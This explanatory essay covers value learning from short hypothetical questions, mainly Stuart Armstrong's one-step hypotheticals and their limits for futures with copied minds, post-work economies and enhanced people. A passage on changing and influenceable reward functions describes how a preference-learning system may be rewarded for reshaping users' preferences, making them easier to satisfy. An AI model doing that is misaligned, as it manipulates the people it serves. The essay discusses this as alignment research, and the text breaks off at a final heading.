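# Eliciting preferences about radically unfamiliar futures through short hypotheticals

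## Short questions, value learners and futures people have no concepts for

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want and acts on what it infers, instead of pursuing a goal its programmers fixed in advance. One way to teach such a system is to describe imagined cases to people and record their reactions. A short hypothetical is a brief question about an imagined case, which the respondent answers at once. Longer reflection is any process in which a person, or a model of one, learns, argues and reconsiders at length before giving a final answer.

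The choice between them matters most for futures unlike anything people know, such as a society with digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience, which might include copies of human minds), an economy that needs no human labour, or a population in which some people have far greater mental abilities than anyone has today. People lack many of the concepts they would need to think about such futures. Can short hypotheticals still capture what people want there? If not, is that the strongest reason to let a value learner rely on longer reflection?

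### Why a value learner would ask about imagined cases

Programmers find it hard to write down everything they mean. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares starts with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body. Cremation meets that description, and a machine acts on what the programmer wrote, without the conditions people unconsciously fill in when they hear "cure cancer". Soares therefore looks at systems that could learn what to value, for example from labelled training data.

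Behaviour is the obvious thing to learn from. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of human choice that AI researchers most often use for this, Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c grows with the expected utility of c. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β rises towards infinity, the probability that they pick the best option approaches one. A system that has observed enough choices infers the utility function U that fits them.

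This inference is ambiguous even for familiar choices. Reversing the signs of both β and U gives exactly the same probabilities, and a negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. The purchases of a shopper who reliably buys what she likes could therefore equally be those of someone who reliably buys what she hates. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that, in general, observed behaviour cannot determine both what people want and how rationally they pursue it, even if we favour simpler explanations.

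Behaviour also covers only situations that have occurred. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never found one there, so no record of his behaviour shows that preference. Statistics can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether a listener will enjoy an unfamiliar band, but for an outcome with no precedent there is no data to correlate. The problem grows as systems gain power, because a program that can reshape an economy has to be right about people's preferences in many more unprecedented situations than a program that picks the next song.

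His remedy is to infer values from other values. In his model the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value that the person places on o for its own sake. Each impact is the difference that o makes, on the person's own picture of how the world works, to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Nobody has to watch Emmanuel Macron's cousin near a scorpion to know how the cousin feels about them: the cousin presumably values health, and scorpions threaten it. This handles plenty of unprecedented outcomes, catastrophes above all, since a catastrophe destroys things that people already care about. It does less for an outcome of which the person has no picture. Someone who cannot say what copied minds would do to marriage, debt or elections has no probabilities to put into the sum, and may have no settled r(o) either.

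Asking people about hypothetical cases can reveal some values that observing their behaviour doesn't. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a system that invents cases for its user to judge. The paper illustrates the idea with the trolley problem. A train driver who cares only about consequences and a driver who follows a rule against diverting harm onto others act alike when one of the tracks is empty. To tell their values apart, the system has to ask about the rare case in which people stand on both tracks and more of them stand ahead. ReQueST first learns from recorded data how its environment behaves. It then generates imagined sequences of behaviour, asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a model of the user's goals on those labels. It favours sequences that it predicts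 to be very good or very bad, that are unlike anything in its data, or on which its current models' predictions differ. In a simple navigation task, the system recognised every unsafe state and never entered one, while agents that learned by earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

These experiments used programs that already had the right labels in place of human users, so they didn't test whether people could understand the questions. ReQueST does have a setting, λ, that bears on comprehension. It chooses each imagined sequence τ to maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures roughly how informative the answer would be and p measures how likely the sequence is in the real environment. Reddy and colleagues warn that users may find the queries incomprehensible when λ is zero. When λ is very high, the system stops looking for interesting cases. Questions about future societies involve the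 same trade-off, but with no equivalent parameter to adjust. The cases that best separate rival values tend to lie far from experience, where respondents also understand least.

### Why some designers keep the questions short

Asking people what they prefer can create a preference. One view is that people discover their values, so the preference exists before the question and the answer reports it accurately or inaccurately. Another is that people construct their values, assembling a preference as they answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take the second view in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

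If that is right, a long exchange is a large intervention. The best measurements of its size come from research on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were more persuasive than a group of humans that included four world debating champions. All these systems had instructions to persuade, so they presumably moved people further than a neutral questioner would.

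It is hard to guarantee that a system stays neutral when its score depends on people's answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes this problem formally. Methods that assume preferences stay fixed may implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences in ways users may not truly want. For example, a system rewarded for satisfying people can score well by making them easier to satisfy. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too risk-averse.

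Short questions are a crude defence against all this, since a brief exchange leaves little room for steering. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the result on irrational agents, has built a proposal around a stricter version that he calls the "one-step hypothetical". But even a short question can bias the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between pieces of behaviour and only the wording of the question varied. One wording nudged people to prefer whatever collected more reward, another to prefer whatever strayed least from the best possible course, and a control wording did neither. The nudge was helpful here, as a system that learned from the nudged answers arrived at near-optimal behaviour more often than one that learned from the control answers.

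### From a quick answer to a million years of thought

Philosophers call it idealization when a theory replaces what a person wants now with what the person would want under better conditions. A short hypothetical involves almost no idealization because it takes people nearly as they are. Correcting a single false belief goes a little further. De Font-Reaulx asks, but does not settle, whether a machine should help someone smoke if that person would quit after learning what smoking does to health. A more demanding theory might be based on what the person would desire with full information or with full experience. The philosopher Dale Dorsey mentions these as separate possibilities.

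In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes one approach that relies on far longer reflection than short questions allow. It involves putting the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a room for 500 years, "or a virtual version of that", and hoping for something aligned at the end.

A reflection that people live through is very different from a simulated one. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a real period of reflection for humanity as a whole, the "Long Reflection", which would start only once humanity had secured itself against existential risks, according to the review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Suggested lengths in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* run from centuries to perhaps a million years. In that time people would found institutions, coin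 words and raise children who found the old debates outdated, and they could stop the process if they disliked where it was going. In a simulated reflection, a system models a person and predicts where their thinking would end up. The computation could finish before any actual person had changed their mind. A value learner that has to act soon cannot wait for the Long Reflection, so in practice it would depend on a simulation or on a real reflection lasting days or weeks.

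### A missing fact, a missing experience, a missing concept

Consider one short hypothetical: "Should a person be allowed to run a thousand copies of themselves?"

A respondent might lack facts, such as how much the hardware would cost or whether the owner could pause a copy and restart it a year later. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. Someone who had assumed the opposite might change their answer after learning this. A sentence or two of briefing would be enough to supply such facts.

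No briefing can convey what it is like to wake up as one of hundreds of copies of yourself, or to hear a copy at the next desk voice your opinions. Respondents understand the description but can't tell how much the situation would bother them, because they have never experienced it.

The words "a person" and "themselves" raise a different difficulty. In ordinary life one body goes with one memory, one career and one death, so nobody has to decide which of these makes someone a single person, but copying can separate them. Shulman and Bostrom remark that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. Knowing the hardware specifications would not settle this, and a thousand copies with long experience of being copies might still disagree. The respondent lacks a concept, in this case a workable way of counting people.

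People who lack a fact can often say which fact they need, but they are more likely to overlook a missing concept because they use a familiar one instead. Asked whether someone should be allowed to make a thousand copies of themselves, one respondent immediately says yes, because what people do with themselves is their own business. Another immediately says no, because nobody could look after a thousand children. The first has treated the copies as parts of the original and the second has treated them as offspring, and neither has noticed making a choice. A value learner that records only the yes and the no has two confident answers but no record that the respondents were in effect answering different questions.

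### Three sample questions

The rule of one person, one vote also fails in the copies question. That rule works partly because new voters take many years to raise and then vote as they please, whereas copies need no childhood. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could go through, in a fraction of a human lifetime, population changes that would take humans several centuries. If every copy votes, the original and the thousand copies cast 1,001 ballots, probably all alike at first, and whoever can afford the most hardware wins elections. If only the original votes, a thousand minds that remember voting last year lose their right to vote.

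The second sample question asks, "If nobody needed to work, should everyone receive the same income?" It draws on the everyday concept of earning a living, which ties income to effort and, through effort, to desert, independence and social standing. Once machines do the producing, that tie is gone, and a respondent who insists that people should get what they earn is applying a sound rule to a world where nobody earns anything. The opening clause is also ambiguous, because an economy might not need human work even though people without other income still need wages. Shulman and Bostrom describe a path on which firms keep producing digital minds until wages fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too low for a human to survive on.

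The third question is "Should people with greatly enhanced minds have the same rights and duties as everyone else?" Modern societies treat adults as roughly equal in ability, at least enough that nearly any adult may sign a contract, consent to surgery or sit on a jury. Children are the main exception, and adults decide for them. With strong enough enhancement, ordinary adults would compare to enhanced ones about as children now compare to their parents, and societies could no longer rely on the assumption of equal ability to settle who may decide for whom. Philosophers disagree about what would follow for moral status. Shulman and Bostrom cite Shelly Kagan, who argues that the psychological capacities behind human moral status can exist to a superhuman degree, so that some beings could count for more than humans do. Others hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing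 could exceed it. A respondent who answers "the same rights for everyone" may hold the second view, or may answer that way only because they have never met anyone whose abilities raised the question.

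## How one proposal defines a short hypothetical and treats extreme cases

In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda that bases a value learner on short hypotheticals and sets rules for questions that go beyond the respondent's concepts. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The AI does most of the inferring, and people supply the assumptions it needs to get the answer right. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that it would produce some ideas useful to other approaches.

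### From passing judgements to a utility function

Since behaviour alone cannot settle what people want, Armstrong looks for preferences in their mental models. His basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two situations along one dimension and holds the rest fixed. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. Facts about the brain don't determine whether these judgements count as preferences, and Armstrong acknowledges that he is assuming they should.

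Two attempts to define the idea formally had failed by the time he wrote *Toy model piece #4*. The original definition split the world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which they are not. A person prefers the foreground y⁺ to the foreground y⁻ if

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every background z.

All else being equal, a world with a chocolate ice cream is better than one with a kick in the groin. But some preferences may not hold against every background. Being rich is better than being poor in almost any society that has existed, but it may mean nothing in one where machines give everyone whatever they ask for, a background that someone who wishes to be rich has not considered.

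Each partial preference also has a weight. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong represents a judgement as a function J that takes two sets of imagined states. Its sign shows which set the person prefers and its size shows how strongly, although he admits that the size is hard to define. In his example about gossip, someone imagining four friends might keep track of who is sleeping with whom and who knows about it, and judge the situation worse if one friend believes a lie. The person leaves everything else about the world unspecified.

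The AI then has to work out what the person's thoughts refer to. Armstrong proposes to do this empirically, by finding which variables inside the head predict which variables outside it. The thought "rich" has a web of connotations, which includes a large bank balance, a big house, the deference of waiters, and other thoughts such as "secure" and "successful". In ordinary life the AI can leave open which of these "rich" means, because they nearly always occur together. He compares this to an image classifier trained only on pictures in which every cat is black and everything black is a cat. "Cat" and "black" are synonyms for that classifier until it encounters something like a black dog.

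To combine the partial preferences, the system groups similar ones and extends each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. It then puts the results on a common scale and, in the simplest version, adds them up:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) measures how well world x satisfies one extended preference, and wᵢ is that preference's weight. Meta-preferences change the weights, so if a person wants to be more generous, generosity gets more weight. But a weak meta-preference need not override a strong preference. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard would not cancel someone's love for a particular person.

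Armstrong wants the procedure to produce a utility function because utility functions tend to stay stable when a system modifies itself and are easier to carry into new situations. He aims for an adequate function rather than an elegant one, since a neat formula might sacrifice preferences that people really have. In *Full toy model for preference learning* he applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, which made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them. The procedure corrects factual mistakes. For example, if someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI keeps the wish for happiness and respect and steers them away from the date. It doesn't correct flaws of character, so a bigot's utility function will also be bigoted.

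### Why Armstrong allows only one step

Very few of a person's preferences are active at any moment. Someone explaining an idea is not thinking about their taste in music, though they could answer a question about it. To learn these dormant preferences, a value learner has to know how the person would respond to questions. Armstrong limits these questions to one-step hypotheticals and defines basic preferences as the ones they bring out. He explains in a footnote that the imagined case may be removed from the person's immediate experience, such as being in space with their family, but not so far removed that it needs a lengthy description, because such a description could sway their opinion.

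*One-step hypothetical preferences* defines the question broadly. It can be a friend's remark, an email or something on a television in the background, as long as it makes the person imagine a situation and judge it, even if they don't answer aloud. It should also be the first such event within a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier questions don't influence the reaction. Nobody could test a real person on every possible question under those conditions, so the AI has to estimate most of the reactions. Armstrong's method therefore relies on a model of the person, as simulated reflection does, but the model has to predict only a moment's thought.

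Armstrong shares the worries that questions create preferences and that a system has a motive to influence the answers it will later act on. He adds that people can come to endorse almost anything in the right circumstances, which could include drugs or brain surgery, so their eventual agreement proves little. He also worries that people's values may drift if they think for a very long time.

Armstrong also wants the AI to look beyond everyday opinions. One of his sample questions asks whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a living tribe of them. He calls such questions the first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The one-step version asks only what people think when they first meet a new problem. Armstrong expects their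 answers to contradict one another more often than answers to everyday questions do, depending on the wording and timing. He still expects the answers to be very informative, because the contradictions follow patterns.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone many times what they would pay for a small violin. The valuations average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the questioner accurately describes the violin as "handmade". The person's meta-preferences could then determine whether their evening self represents them best, or whether their liking for handmade things is deep or fleeting. In practice, a questioner gets one or two answers before the questions change how the person feels about the violin. A reader asked whether the later answers were really the tainted ones, since we usually expect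 opinions to improve with thought.

It is hard to say who is right in the violin example. The reader has a stronger case when the question is whether people may run a thousand copies of themselves. A respondent who says yes because the copies are "just me" could notice that assumption if asked whether they would say the same of a thousand children. Under the one-step rule, that follow-up counts as interference.

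In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong also separates simple answers from composite ones, using the fire at Notre-Dame, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. He asks whether ten firefighters should save the relic if there is a 10% chance that all of them die. One person answers at once that no object is worth a life. Armstrong himself tentatively answers no after considering the relic's history, the people who would miss it, the risks that firefighters accept and the one expected death. Only the quick answer is a partial preference. The AI can collect the many partial preferences within Armstrong's answer, but his conclusion doesn't count as one because he never formed it within a single mental model. Similarly, if someone is asked about copied minds, an immediate yes can be used directly as data, but a carefully reasoned answer contributes only the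 partial preferences it contains.

People have conditional meta-preferences, such as wanting to adopt a view if they hear a convincing argument for it. Armstrong accepts these when a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person is enough to meet the condition, and he gives them more weight when they fit a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be. But honouring a meta-preference such as "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it" would remove the one-step limit altogether. He suggests that this meta-preference might cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing.

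That works against competing theories, but much less well against someone who wants to understand a question before their answer counts. A person who has never had to distinguish bodily survival from continuity of memory may need a long explanation to see why copying forces a choice between them, and they may sincerely want one. The rule that excludes persuasive nonsense also excludes that explanation.

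### When familiar concepts come apart

One-step hypotheticals can still be about very strange things, including heaven, hell and conscious plants. Armstrong's general rule is to give answers about extreme situations less weight, because the usual connotations of a concept may no longer hold together there. A conscious plant, for example, might not be a plant in the sense we understand. Increasing the AI's uncertainty about an answer would have the same effect as giving the answer less weight. The respondent may feel certain, in which case the designer is overriding their confidence.

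He would discard some answers as factually wrong. People often imagine that reaching a goal will bring lasting satisfaction, for example, when they would soon get used to it. In other answers, he would replace the concept. Someone who prefers "natural" products usually assumes that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and these ideas carry over to unfamiliar worlds better than "natural" does. Similarly, a ban on artificial genetic modification might or might not be compatible with selective breeding that achieves the same result, depending on whether the person objects to the technique or to remaking living things at all.

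Armstrong gives another example that separates three things people run together. A rich man considers what he would want if he were poor:

- If he really became poor, he would put spending ahead of saving.
- He now believes that, if he were poor, he would put saving first.
- He now says that, if he were poor, he would ask his personal accountant for a plan.

Armstrong discards the plan with the accountant because it is based on a false picture of poverty. Using the preference the man would have once poor seems more promising, but he doesn't have that preference today and may never have it. It would also depend on how he lost his money, since medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a bad investment could leave him wanting different things. An AI that could influence how he lost it could therefore influence the preference it was meant to learn. Using his present belief avoids that problem, but he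 is wrong about how he would feel, so he could end up poor, constrained by what his rich self had wanted and furious about it. Armstrong doesn't choose between the two, but wants a method of synthesis that reaches an acceptable result whichever it favours.

Anyone asked today about life as an upload is in the rich man's position, with the added difficulty that no one has yet been uploaded. Armstrong suggests that the AI might simply avoid situations where it is unclear what people's preferences imply. If uploads were similar but not identical to the original minds, for example, human flourishing might have disappeared altogether, so he would rather avoid that world than work out what people's preferences mean there. He doesn't consider strangeness alone a problem, and sees a world with spaceships and uploads but the same morality as now as essentially today's world with more advanced technology.

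Armstrong turned this into a rule in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. A situation gets an automatic penalty when the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer hold in it, though other preferences can outweigh the penalty. His main example is a race of willing slaves. Slavery ordinarily involves coercion and misery, but this species wants to serve. A similar case is Douglas Adams's cow-like creature that recommends its own liver to diners. If such beings already exist, Armstrong thinks some decisions are easy, since there is little point in freeing slaves who want to serve. But he would rather build robots that feel nothing and grow meat in vats than create such beings.

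*Toy model piece 3 close and distant situations* gives a reason not to just down-weight uncertain answers. Each world in the model has between 0 and 100 smiling people and contains either chocolate or art. The default world has 45 smiling people and art. One partial preference says that more smiles are better, but it applies only to worlds with art and between 40 and 50 smiling people. After Armstrong puts this preference on a common scale, five of these familiar worlds rank above all the distant ones and five rank below them. The person has no opinion about the distant worlds, but the calculation treats this as neutrality. A maximiser would then leave a slightly disappointing familiar world for one that the person has never thought about. Adding a preference for nearby worlds corrects the ranking, but only barely, and Armstrong warns that this preference needs careful scaling.

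An invented example shows how the rules interact. Suppose a future of copied minds scores 0.9 because nobody dies, −0.6 because nobody is unique any more and 0.5 because everyone chose freely:

0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8

A familiar future scores 0.5, so the copied minds win. But copying has disrupted the concepts of death and uniqueness, so the value learner multiplies those two scores by 0.3:

0.27 − 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.59

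The copied minds still win. A default penalty of 0.2 brings them down to 0.39, and now the familiar future wins.

All of this depends on judgements that the formula doesn't supply, such as whether the copies chose freely or only the originals did. If copying has disrupted "free choice" too, the system should multiply all three scores by 0.3. The total is then 0.24, and the familiar future scores higher without any penalty being applied.

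A lower weight also doesn't always make the system more cautious. Suppose someone who dislikes copying much more gives the same future 0.3, −0.9 and 0.5, a total of −0.1. Multiplying the first two scores by 0.3 raises the total to 0.32. A future this person rejects now looks fairly attractive, because the discount weakens objections as much as enthusiasm. A penalty can only count against a future, but if other people are going to create digital minds whatever the AI does, every available future is distant, and taking 0.2 off all of them leaves their order unchanged.

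### Wei Dai's objection about consciousness

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, objected to the step that extends partial preferences to all possible worlds. He values positive conscious experience. To extend that preference, an AI would have to decide whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having such an experience. Dai does not know how to do this himself and could not see how standard machine learning would do it. Humans seem to tackle such questions by doing philosophy, so he proposed working out what people do when they philosophise and teaching that to the AI.

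Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do the task, but replied that the problem belonged earlier in the process, in the part that connects words to the world through webs of connotations. This moves the difficulty without reducing it. Replacing a concept with its connotations works for "natural" because health and low pollution are much of what people wanted from natural products. Speech, facial expressions and a living brain usually accompany consciousness, but they are mostly signs that someone has experiences. A value learner that replaced consciousness with these connotations could fill the world with programs that smile and chat, whether or not they felt anything.

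Dai pressed the point in another discussion, using the example of the philosopher William MacAskill, who works out his values by doing philosophy. Dai asked whether an AI would have to learn philosophy from MacAskill to respect his meta-preferences. Armstrong said that one could run a simulated MacAskill until he believed he had found a good method. Armstrong thought his own system would more likely produce something MacAskill could accept while finding parts of it ad hoc. Armstrong considers that adequate because he doubts that there is a single correct set of values to find. Dai was unsure whether there is one, and feared locking in people's values before anyone understood how to improve them. If there are moral truths about digital minds, an answer that seems acceptable to someone today could be badly wrong.

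### Is the penalty just status quo bias?

Armstrong acknowledges that his default penalty adds status quo bias. He thinks this is justified because people should be prudent when they define their values and leave any recklessness for when they carry them out.

One reader tested this by reversing the direction of change. Suppose we already lived in a happier world where everyone's desires were compatible and nobody could conceive of liberty or prestige. Would we want to change it into ours? If not, our attachment to our present values may come only from starting here. The reader came to agree that such cases are ambiguous and that some bias is reasonable, but still worried that the rule would permit only changes that make nobody worse off. Armstrong replied that he fixes the starting set of values, and that the system can then trade some of those values against others. He is trying to synthesise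 the values of actual people, so a world that served different values would be a loss by those people's standards, however content its inhabitants were.

Armstrong also thinks that people's own meta-preferences can remove the penalty. The old connotations of sexuality no longer go together, and the same is now happening with gender. People who wanted to respect their own later reflection might well accept these changes. Armstrong has strong meta-preferences of this kind and expects that, on reflection, he would approve of some future changes that would worry him at first. But in this example, his rule depends on reflection that his one-step questions leave out. People became comfortable with new ideas about sexuality through decades of argument and growing familiarity. A person who answers one question about copied minds has had neither, so the penalty remains unless the system predicts what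 they would conclude after longer reflection.

### Why a maximiser overrates strange futures

Another reader of *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* gave a defence that doesn't depend on attachment to the present. A good maximiser brings about whichever future it rates highest, so if it rates a future far too high, it creates that future. This does more damage than missing an opportunity because it rated a future too low.

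Suppose 100 futures are equally good and the system judges each with normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, it will overrate its top-ranked future by about 2.5. With 10 futures the figure is about 1.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. Now suppose 50 of the 100 futures are familiar and judged with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other 50 are distant and judged with a standard deviation of 1. The system will overrate the top-ranked familiar future by about 0.45 on average and the top-ranked distant one by about 2.25. It will almost always choose a distant future, even though all 100 are equally good.

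Armstrong called this an interesting take. Asked four years later whether he agreed, he answered, "I believe I do."

The argument supports giving noisy answers less weight, and it even suggests how much less. If the true values of futures vary around zero with variance s², and the errors in judging them have variance σ², the best estimate multiplies each raw score by

s² / (s² + σ²)

A multiplier of 0.3, as in the copied-minds example, is right when the error variance is about 2.3 times the variance of the true values. The further penalty of 0.2 is much harder to justify with this argument. The same reader pointed out that a system that tracks a full range of estimates instead of a single number doesn't need Armstrong's rule. For such a system, an extra penalty makes sense only if distant futures are worse on average, and noisy answers are not evidence that they are.

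### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

From August 2020, Armstrong treated distant situations as part of a wider problem he called model splintering. This happens when a system has a goal defined by certain features of the world, and its picture of the world then changes so that those features no longer fit together as they did. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the goal to the new picture. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from September 2022, he gives temperature as an example. The old idea behind "it feels hot today" has two valid successors, one in physics, where temperature is the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and another in the neuroscience of sensation.

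The theory separates two conditions that are easy to confuse when using a short hypothetical. Sometimes people have a real preference but haven't described it in enough detail, and more questions will help. At other times the preference itself is undefined, and the system has to find some way to resolve the ambiguity because asking for feedback will not be enough. In a November 2021 piece written with help from his colleague Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong called the second kind of situation morally underdefined. One of his examples is a Croatian communist of the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. He could be all three while Yugoslavia held together. After the country broke up, asking what he had really wanted in 1985 might produce an answer that hadn't existed in 1985.

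By the time of the interview, Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation at a company called Aligned AI, which had released a test for image classifiers. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The classifier is then given smiling faces marked "sad". A good system should detect that the expression and the text no longer match, and propose both as possible meanings of its original labels. Armstrong found that the unlabelled pictures show which features are worth separating. An image of one digit above another contains hundreds of usable features, including details as small as the curve on one side of a zero. The system has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features only when it is given an image of a zero above a one.

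A value learner with this ability could improve on the raw answers to the copies question. It could identify that "one person" might mean one body or one stream of memories, and keep both readings open where the respondent had seen only one. But no one has unlabelled examples of a society of copies, so the system would have to generate them from its own model of the world. That model would have to correctly represent which features copying separates.

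The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked how a system could tell which changes matter. The Bitcoin blockchain, a shared record of transactions, reaches an unprecedented length almost every day, but nobody's values should change as a result. Turning off everyone's consciousness would also be unprecedented, and it would matter more than anything. Armstrong relied on human judgement to distinguish such cases. Nothing in people's preferences or meta-preferences suggests that they want their values to reverse when the blockchain reaches a certain length, so a system that has learned those preferences should dismiss the idea. Filan then asked what would happen if the system averaged opposite extrapolations and ended up caring about nothing. Armstrong answered that past consistency counts as evidence against a sudden reversal. He conceded that his cautious way of combining candidates was a placeholder,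 which works when people's aims can coexist but fails when one is the exact opposite of another.

Armstrong had a mathematical framework by then, but he was not sure it was useful except as an aid to thinking. He felt that whether human values would extend safely to extreme situations was more a question for experiment than for theory. His best historical example of such an extension is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He counts it as a success, though it went far beyond what the original authors intended. He added that equal rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Living Neanderthals or highly intelligent chimpanzees would blur that line, and one option he mentioned was not to create such cases.

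He also said that many people had misunderstood his approach as relying on human feedback to choose between extrapolations. He considers asking people a stopgap for present systems and thinks it will ultimately not work. He worried more about getting the right option onto the list than about choosing from it. If a system is unsure whether we want happy people or videos of happy people, a single reply can settle it, but most of the work has gone into finding the right option to include. A respondent who can think of copies only as parts of the original or as its offspring can choose between those two readings, but we couldn't tell from their choice if both were wrong.

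## Whether people can want something they have no concept of

A respondent who says yes to the thousand copies may not have had that preference before being asked. AI researchers rarely say whether they assume such preferences already exist. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether preferences exist before people are asked about them, and philosophers have a related dispute about whether judgements of very strange cases are worth anything.

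### Values built while answering

Survey designers usually assume that people already have the values being measured. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter that first appeared in 1980, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that when people do not know what they want, the questions can become a major influence on the values they express. A confusing question adds random error, and a question that hints at a correct answer shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. People may also sound more extreme than they are, because the question suggests they ought to have a clear opinion.

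The wording of the copies question could affect people's answers. "Allowed" presents copying as a freedom that somebody might take away, and "themselves" hints that the copies are the same person as the original. Asking whether someone may "create a thousand people who remember being them" would probably draw more objections, although it describes the same act.

In 1991 Fischhoff arranged researchers' assumptions about values along a range. At one end, people have articulated values and a ready answer to whatever an investigator asks. At the other, they have only basic values and must infer anything more specific, except on matters so familiar that they have settled them through experience and thought. In between, people have stable views on part of an issue. A researcher can err in either direction. Someone whose religion teaches that only God makes persons may have a ready answer about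 copies of people, and a researcher who assumed that nobody has one would wrongly dismiss it. For most respondents, the greater danger is reading too much into a quick reply. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, place themselves towards the basic-values end. ("Labile" means easily changed.) They add that people who infer a preference look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative.

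The first evidence that people construct preferences came from gambling. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a study in a Las Vegas casino that used two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other, a long shot, gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the long shot.

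Write H for the safer bet, L for the long shot, and C for the price a person puts on each. If people are indifferent between a bet and their own price for it, then

C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L) > C(H)

where ~ means indifference and ≻ means preference. The chain ends where it began, so either these people's preferences really run in a circle or their prices do not measure what the bets are worth to them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman told the two apart by also offering cash sums between the two prices. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, choosing and pricing had produced different orderings.

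Slovic attributes much of this gap to the kind of thinking each task invites. People choosing between options look for a reason and find one in the most important feature, while people naming an amount have to weigh features against each other. In a problem about road safety, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme. If the same holds for copies, people will answer a yes-or-no question mostly by reacting to whatever stands out, which for many would be personal freedom. Asking how many copies a person may run would lead them to consider crowding, wages and votes. A value learner that used both questions might infer two incompatible policies from one respondent's answers.

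People may still bring some stable judgments to an unfamiliar question. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, discuss an experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the multiples hardly differed. The first group rated an alcohol-related death at 0.91 of the standard and the second at 0.89, and across all the causes the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94. Their dollar values therefore differed by a factor of about 100, so these people seem to have had a stable sense of which deaths were worse but no sense of what a death was worth in money.

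Something similar may be true of copied minds. A respondent could be sure that deleting a copy is worse than pausing it, and that pausing it is worse than making it work late, but still have no view on how much any of these matters relative to the original's freedom. The comparisons would be worth recording, but Armstrong's procedure adds up weighted preferences, so it also requires these relative weights. On the constructive view, the questioner would be helping to create them.

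### Preferences discovered through practice

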